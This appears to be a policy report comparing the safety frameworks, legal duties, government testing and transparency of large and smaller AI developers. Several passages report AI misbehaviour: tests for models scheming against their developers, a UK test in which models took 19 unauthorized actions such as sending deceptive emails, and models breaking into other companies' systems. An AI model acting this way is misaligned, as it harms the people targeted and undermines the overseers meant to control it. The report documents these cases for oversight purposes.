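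G42's result suggests that a company without much in-house expertise can produce a relatively strong framework if it gets help. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies under less pressure to carry out their commitments can more easily publish ambitious ones. The second explanation could also apply to G42, whose models are further from the frontier. If it is right, the real gap between the leaders and the rest is larger than the scores suggest.

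### Cohere's disagreement

Most of the frameworks focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cohere's concentrates instead on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, according to METR.

Cohere explicitly rejects the risks of radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that act autonomously or copy themselves. It says studies of how likely these risks are remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and often lack a clear theory of how the harm would come about or a developed method for measuring it.

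This position is more serious than that of most companies, which leave out some risks without explaining why. Cohere also has a point about the state of the research, since few companies have concrete plans for dealing with loss of control. The median score of all twelve companies for measures against it is 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, is 30%. Still, Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions.

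Cohere's argument is weak because poor evidence about a severe risk is a reason to investigate it, at least for a company whose models might pose it. Testing methods have also improved. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Cohere would have a better case if it argued that its models are too weak to be dangerous in these ways and promised to revisit the question once they improve.

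Disagreement about risks explains only part of Cohere's 8% score. Its choice of risks should affect its scores most in risk identification and risk analysis. If it matched the conglomerates' average in both, its total would rise to about 12%, still well below theirs. On one risk identification criterion, ranking risks by likelihood and severity, Cohere scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies.

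Governance is Cohere's bigger problem, because even a company concerned only with malware must decide who can block a release. Cohere scored 10% for its rules on such decisions and 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, but it got some credit for giving its chief scientist authority over risk and for having outsiders test its security.

### Why raters disagree

The ranking of the large companies depends on who rates them. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

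AI Lab Watch and SaferAI rate companies differently mostly because AI Lab Watch covers many kinds of safety work, whereas SaferAI scores only the text of the framework. A company with a strong research program and a vague policy will therefore score higher with AI Lab Watch than with SaferAI. Meta does well with SaferAI because its framework sets out how particular disasters might unfold and describes how the company will look for new risks after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for hedged wording, such as saying that it may update its safety arguments "if deemed necessary".

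Graders can disagree even when they look at the same kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its underlying evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, though they were also reading newer versions of both frameworks than SaferAI had.

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above Google DeepMind and Meta in both SaferAI's scores and the institute's framework grades, so their lead is fairly certain. The smaller developers' position is less certain because the institute rates neither Magic nor Cohere. METR's count of common elements supports Cohere's last place but would put Magic in the middle.

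### Weaker pledges at the top

Several of the leading companies have replaced their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to a version from May 2025. Anthropic issued a substantially different framework in February 2026 and had revised it again by the end of April. Google DeepMind and Meta also published new versions that April.

The most important change is that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. The original framework committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic did publish a long explanation of its reasons for the change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with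 unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

Google DeepMind had already loosened its framework in 2025. The third version, unlike the second, allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The new version also replaced three named oversight councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

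OpenAI and Meta have weakened their pause pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since said that they support having the option to slow or pause development, but neither has committed to doing so first. Their support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify.

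One reasonable argument for making pledges conditional, noted by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on. But if every company measures itself against its rivals, one company lowering its standards allows the others to lower theirs.

These changes narrow the gap between the leaders and the smaller developers without any improvement by the smaller developers. The effect on the scores is probably modest, because SaferAI gave Anthropic's old pause policy 50% and the policy is only one of the criteria in risk analysis. Even if Anthropic scored zero for all of risk analysis, its total would be 29%, three times the average for Magic and Cohere. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Magic had conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither. SaferAI gave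 both companies 25% or less for their pause policies.

Smaller developers' standards also matter more because some larger companies' pledges depend on what other developers do. In the framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might reduce its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind measures some of its thresholds against widely available models. A smaller developer that released a sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards could therefore give larger companies grounds to relax theirs.

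## Checking promises and legal duties

The most detailed check of whether AI companies keep their promises covers eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that companies made to the White House in 2023, before most safety frameworks existed. The startups that signed have shown less evidence of keeping them than the leading developers have, but the same is true of several very large companies.

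### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers probe their models for dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

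In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence in what each company had published by December 31, 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

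One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the startup Inflection did, so Inflection outscored OpenAI and Anthropic on this indicator.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its model weights from theft extremely well, said nothing about it for security reasons, and scored zero. In other respects, the scoring is lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

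| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80% | 82% |
| Large corporations, signed July 2023 | Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 71% |
| Large corporations, signed September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Adobe 37% | 47% |
| Startups, both rounds | Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% | 39% |
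| Large corporation, signed July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI lower scores than its table of individual results does. The figures above come from the table because its scores, not the text's, produce the published averages for each round of signatories.

### Early signatories and large companies

The seven July signatories average 69.0% and the eight September signatories 44.6%. This difference is a poor measure of the gap between large and small companies because both groups consist mostly of large ones. Six of the seven July signatories are now conglomerates or large independents, and the September group has five large corporations and three startups.

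In the September group, the large corporations average 47% and the startups 40%, a difference of about two indicators out of 30. The July and September groups differ by more than seven indicators, so size explains little of the difference between the rounds. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last, though it signed less than six months before the cutoff for evidence.

Inflection is the only startup in the July group, and its 37% is far below the other six companies' average of 74%. But Inflection is a poor test of what a small company can do, because Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the July signatories that summer how they had kept their promises, Inflection was the only one that did not respond.

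Anthropic is a better test because it still had fewer than a thousand employees. It came second, but it had raised far more money than Cohere or Stability AI, so its score does not show that a company can do this work cheaply.

Wang and colleagues doubt that the July signatories scored better because they had more time, since both groups had over 15 months. They suggest instead that the July signatories' businesses fit the commitments better. This is plausible, because these were mostly companies building the most capable general-purpose models, and the commitments were about such models.

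The six top companies also all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group. Membership itself earned points under the rubric, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks, but it can account for only a point or two of this large gap.

### Promises that did not apply

Some commitments made little sense for some signatories. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave them full marks for watermarking anyway. This raised the scores of companies such as Cohere, which got four of its 13 points this way.

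They did the opposite for the security of model weights. Companies that mostly do not develop models could still score zero for not describing how they protect weights. Meta also scored zero, but anyone could download the weights of its best-known models, so it had less to protect.

Removing both commitments leaves 23 indicators. The July group would then average about 68% and the September group 40%, a slightly wider gap than before. Inapplicable promises therefore do not explain why the later signatories did worse.

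The wording of the promises differed too. The July version covered models more powerful than any on the market so, taken literally, it did not bind a company until it built one. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it applied to Cohere's next model even if that model was well behind OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every company on its flagship model.

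The startups' weaknesses were also uneven. Cohere scored 71% on public reporting, the same as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. But none of the four startups published results of safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and neither did Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did. The evidence is almost two years old, so it better reflects how companies treated their first major promises than what they do today.

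### American laws exempt smaller developers

In 2023, a company that published nothing about its risks was at worst breaking a promise. The law now requires some of these practices, but the most demanding requirements apply only to companies with high revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers", so a small AI lab inside a conglomerate counts as large. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, defines an affiliate as any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it.

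Only large frontier developers must write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a transparency report that every frontier developer must publish. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part in them.

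| Developer | Safety framework | Basic transparency report | Results of risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Over 10²⁶ operations only | Exempt | Must publish | Exempt |
| No model over 10²⁶ operations | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also requires a transparency report from all frontier developers, but a published safety protocol only from large ones. The law does not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

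New York's law originally defined large developers by computing power rather than revenue. An amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change favors well-funded startups, because a company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers can train a very powerful model and stay below the threshold. The old test would have matched the risk better, since low revenue doesn't make a company's model less dangerous.

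### What a missing document means

These exemptions affect how to read the scorecards. Cohere's recurring revenue is less than half the threshold, so neither state is likely to require it to publish a framework, but it published one anyway. California has required Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to publish frameworks since January. Having a framework is therefore no longer a sign that a large American developer is unusually careful, though the framework's contents may be.

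Whether an exemption excuses a missing framework depends on what the company has promised:

- Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which have no exemption for small companies. Z.ai's revenue is probably low enough to exempt it from the American duty, but both companies have still broken their promise.
- DeepSeek is not a Seoul signatory. If its revenue or training compute is below the thresholds, the lack of a framework breaks neither a promise nor the law.
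- Alibaba has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it can't claim the exemption for smaller companies. It is exempt only if its models fall below the compute threshold or it is beyond the reach of California's law.

Outsiders often cannot tell which row of the table a company belongs in without figures for its training compute. A missing framework is a gap in safety practice whether or not the law allows it, but the exemption matters for explaining the gap. If smaller developers start publishing frameworks soon after their revenue passes $500 million, the reason may be the law rather than the companies' growing maturity.

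### Europe's threshold is lower

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for its main safety duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks. A startup that is exempt in California can therefore have substantial duties in Europe.

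The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies, including startups, to comply. But the EU generally limits that category to companies with fewer than 250 employees, and Mistral has almost certainly outgrown it since its latest funding round. The Act also exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. The table shows the better-known signatories and some notable absences, and again gives xAI its own row.

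| Class | Signed in full | Signed the safety chapter only | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large independent | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | None |
| Conglomerate | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft | None | Alibaba Cloud, Meta, Nvidia |
| xAI | None | xAI | None |
| Smaller | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral, Pleias | None | DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Smaller developers in Europe and Canada signed the code as readily as the American giants. Meta was the most prominent company to refuse, saying the code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the rest of the code "overreach". No Chinese company of any size signed. Mistral, which ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's index, accepted safety rules that Meta, which ranked fourth, rejected.

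Some signatories have few safety duties, so a signature proves less than it seems to. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Pleias trains small language models, so the chapter on systemic risk may not apply to them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies without systemic-risk models can sign that chapter voluntarily if they name the models it will cover. Refusing to sign is not a violation. Meta, which refused, must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

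Mistral's signature means more because its largest models probably exceed the EU's threshold. If so, the code commits the company to writing a safety framework and sharing it with the Commission's AI Office. The EU requires such disclosures to regulators rather than to the public, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in its summary of the California law. Mistral may therefore have a framework that no rater has seen. That would make its safety work better than its grades suggest, but an unpublished framework would not satisfy the Seoul commitments.

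The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to usefully compare how well large and small companies obey the rules. The Commission has also said signatories may need time to put some measures in place, such as the code's cybersecurity requirements.

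### The September 2026 accord

The newest American promises include no smaller developers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord calls for each company to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the findings of internal and external auditors, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

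Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

It is doubtful that smaller developers were unwilling to sign, because the accord was an agreement among people who were already coming to a White House lunch. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text and sent it around before the lunch, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support among the guests.

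*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 people who had accepted invitations, including the heads of chipmakers, software companies and investment firms, but nobody from a smaller frontier developer such as Reflection AI or Thinking Machines Lab. The list shows only acceptances, so smaller developers may have been invited and declined. But they have often signed up to commitments when governments asked. Cohere, for example, joined the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. It is therefore more likely that smaller developers were not invited than that they refused.

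Even a company as large as Apple may not have been invited, according to a single report by 汤 (2026), *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法*.

Two giants, Microsoft and Amazon, are the clearest cases of companies that could have signed the accord and did not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch and probably saw the text, since Zuckerberg had circulated it beforehand. They may not have refused, though, because their attendance does not establish that anyone asked them to sign.

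### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.

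Those controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company is to have minimum standards for them by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

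If the companies meet these deadlines, the largest American developers will soon have auditors and board committees that most smaller ones lack. Raters could reasonably give credit for both, since an independent audit is useful whatever prompted it. They should not mark smaller developers down for not signing an accord that they may not have had the chance to join. Those developers can still take the same steps on their own. A board committee costs little, though a thorough outside audit could be expensive for a startup.

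The companies can also meet the deadlines without a finished audit. They must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

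## Comparing access for government testing before release

Under the September accord, six large American companies will hire the auditors who check their work. Government testers are more independent than auditors hired this way. Agencies in the United States and Britain have had early access to some models since 2024, and all five companies known to have testing agreements with the US agency are large. That doesn't mean smaller developers refused testing. The agencies largely decide whom to test, and the latest American testing scheme appears to leave out open-weight models.

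The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, used to be called the AI Safety Institute.

### From agreement to feedback

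Testing before release usually starts with a voluntary agreement. The US center signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

The company then hands over a model, often with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers want such versions because they learn little about a model's abilities from a refusal. A model that declines to break into a network may still be able to do it for someone who gets around the refusal.

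The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK agency was then called, described its testing methods. Automated question sets give a quick but shallow picture of what a model can do and help experts decide where to spend longer trying to draw out dangerous abilities and break the safeguards. Other tests compare what people can do with the model and with a web search, or give the model tools and let it work on its own. The US center concentrates its testing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the center's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

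Testing models without safeguards is risky. In July 2026, the UK institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off some of their cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute has since been adding network controls and live monitoring. These precautions take staff and money, so an agency can't easily start testing models from another dozen companies.

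After the tests, the agency tells the company what it found and may suggest fixes. The published descriptions mention no obligation for the company to make these fixes or delay a release. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". The UK institute says that it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for the developer's decision to release. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is not legally binding.

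Governments can still apply pressure in other ways. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market in June 2026 by putting them under export controls. It then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again. After that, American companies may find official advice hard to ignore, even when following it is voluntary.

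### Who has an agreement

The US center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The British AI Security Institute's *Blog* is the best record of which companies' models the institute tests. It lists pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done jointly with the US center in late 2024. A year later, the institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that the institute's specialists also look for weaknesses in both companies' safeguards.

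The institute's other agreements with large developers are newer. Its December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind focuses on basic research into safety and security, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it had agreed to joint testing of its frontier models and safeguards in the US and the UK. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* implied that xAI had also agreed to tests by both agencies, but the UK institute's blog mentions no agreement with xAI.

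Two smaller developers made an earlier, looser promise. Mistral and Inflection joined several large companies at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 in agreeing that government agencies could test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The table compares that promise with what followed. A dash means no agreement appears in NIST's announcements up to May 2026 or on the UK institute's blog up to late October.

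| Developer | Class | Joined 2023 summit agreement | US testing agreement | Arrangement with the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large independent | Yes | August 2024 | Tests of models and safeguards |
| Anthropic | Large independent | Yes | August 2024 | Tests of models and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Conglomerate | Yes | May 2026 | Research agreement |
| Microsoft | Conglomerate | Yes | May 2026 | Tests of models and safeguards |
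| xAI | Conglomerate | No | May 2026 | – |
| Amazon | Conglomerate | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | Conglomerate | Yes | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | Conglomerate | No | – | – |
| Mistral | Smaller | Yes | – | – |
| Inflection | Smaller | Yes | – | – |
| Cohere | Smaller | No | – | General memorandum on AI |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | No | – | – |
| Z.ai | Smaller | No | – | – |

Of the companies that made the 2023 promise, both large independents and two of the four conglomerates later signed with the US center, but neither of the smaller developers did. Size was not the only factor, since Anthropic was still fairly small when it signed in 2024, and Amazon and Meta were still not on the center's list almost two years later. xAI signed only after SpaceX had taken it over.

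Cohere comes closest to an exception. In June 2025 it signed memoranda with Canada and the UK. It plans to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on research into practical risks and better safeguards, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is a broad statement of intent about using and developing AI. Neither memorandum is known to give officials access to models before release.

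The UK institute works with at least one startup, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. The institute has access to the company's most advanced voice models for controlled experiments, according to The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs*. ElevenLabs says the three-year project studies how well people can tell that they are talking to an AI. This is very different from testing whether an unreleased general-purpose model can help with weapons, but it suggests the institute will work with a smaller company if its technology is relevant enough.

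### Refusing and not being asked

Neither agency appears to publish a list of the companies it has approached, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company refused testing or was never invited. The agencies' budgets make it likely that some companies were never invited. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). MLex (2025) reported that the UK institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, but the institute said in 2024 that it could not test every released model.

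The AI Security Institute chooses models by how likely they are to have harmful abilities (judged partly by the computing power used in training) and by how accessible they will be. The first criterion makes large companies' models more likely to be chosen, because those companies can afford more computing power. The second should do the same for open-weight models. It makes sense to skip a startup's weak model, but not an open-weight model close to the frontier. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

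Mistral's absence is hard to explain, given what it agreed to in 2023. The agencies may have lost interest. They could test Mistral's open-weight models without asking the company, but the UK institute's blog doesn't mention any such test, which suggests that Mistral is not a priority for the institute. That wouldn't fully excuse Mistral, which could have paid a private firm to test its models. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of Mistral doing so.

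For DeepSeek and Z.ai, country probably matters more than size. The US center's job includes assessing "adversary" systems and looking for hidden backdoors in them, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A Chinese company of any size seems very unlikely to give such an agency its unreleased models. But Z.ai could have commissioned outside tests elsewhere, and it says it did not.

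### The unpublished August framework

President Trump tried to make early testing more systematic with an order issued on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to write a framework under which companies can submit models for up to 30 days before release. The order says this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the government may classify that decision process.

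*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials finished the voluntary testing framework on time and that its tests measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on August 4, but the administration does not plan to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though one source said it defined neither term clearly. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments where even the company's employees have limited access.

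Smaller and open-source labs worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private, according to Nolan. They also fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models.

The last complaint is the strongest. If the framework covers only closed models, a startup that wants the government to test an open-weight model before release has no clear way to arrange it. The framework would also miss the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. Smaller developers might benefit from being left out, since they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. But if they are left out, it would be unfair to mark them down for not taking part.

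The large companies' influence is harder to judge. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting, but did not name the smaller ones. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework. Even the smaller companies that attended may have had little say, because officials had already written a draft.

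The administration has given little public explanation for the secrecy. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside input, though the order's provision for classification suggests it was national security. There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. The UK institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results.

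That argument is much weaker for the rules on which models qualify for testing. Knowing whether its model qualifies for a hacking test would not help a startup cheat on the test. A developer could try to keep a model just below a published threshold to avoid testing, but it has little reason to, because it can already decline the test.

### Tests of models that are already public

Governments do test smaller developers' models, but usually after release. If a model's weights are open, they can test it without the developer's help or consent. According to NIST, the US center tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro by running it on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, the center then reproduced a score that DeepSeek had reported on a science test.

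Testers had less freedom with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Moonshot opened it to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the US and UK agencies could run, according to their joint assessment published on July 23, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agencies estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so this estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models. The UK institute planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out.

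The Kimi K3 assessment left Moonshot about four days to withhold the weights if the results were alarming. Z.ai had no such chance with GLM-5.2, which it released with open weights on June 16, before the US center published its assessment on July 17 (NIST, 2026).

Open weights make a model easier to test but make it harder to act on the results, because the developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released. Testing after release still gives network defenders warning.

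Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to get their models tested before release. They also deserve no credit for a test that an agency ran after release without their help.

### Why taking part proves little

A testing agreement shows that a company lets officials examine its models, but not what they found or whether the company fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US center for longer than any other company, yet both confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems. xAI signed an agreement in May, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D- for risk assessment based on evidence they reviewed a few weeks later. A company with no agreement could, in principle, test its models more thoroughly with private experts.

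Raters can't use the results instead, because the agencies keep many of them private. The UK institute publishes only a selection and withholds sensitive findings. The US center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. An agency could also have tested a smaller developer's unreleased model without announcing it, even where the table shows a dash.

The US center's independence is in doubt too. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now temporarily in charge. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

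Critics fear that officials could now soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more influence and money. If the critics are right, the center's results for large American companies will become less trustworthy, since theirs are the unreleased models it can test. Its tests of open-weight models are easier to check because other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

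## Comparing public disclosure

Government testers keep many of their results private, so outsiders depend heavily on what companies publish. In Stanford's index of corporate transparency, smaller developers score about as well on average as OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of them beat every large company except IBM. But on the parts of the index about safety, smaller developers again come last.

### How a company earns a point

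*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, most of them about one flagship model per company. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into the model, such as training data, labor, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

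A company has to be specific to get a point. The *AI21 Transparency Report*, from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, gave the size of the company's model where the researchers wanted the size of its training data, and got no point for it. But a company can sometimes get a point by admitting that it doesn't know. Writer, an American startup that sells AI to businesses, got one for saying it did not know how data workers are paid and protected.

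Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with an AI agent helping to search. A company writing its own report could reveal things it had never published, while the researchers could only use what was already public. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. All 13 companies could respond to their draft scores, which rose by almost ten points on average as a result.

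As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the index was from December 2025, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also uses the 2025 results. The scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the companies may disclose more or less today.

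### Scores by size class

| Developer | Class | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Conglomerate | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Smaller | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Smaller | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Large independent | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Conglomerate | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Conglomerate | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | Large independent | 35 | Company |
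| DeepSeek | Smaller | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | Conglomerate | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba Cloud | Conglomerate | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Smaller | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Smaller | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Not yet part of SpaceX | 14 | Researchers |

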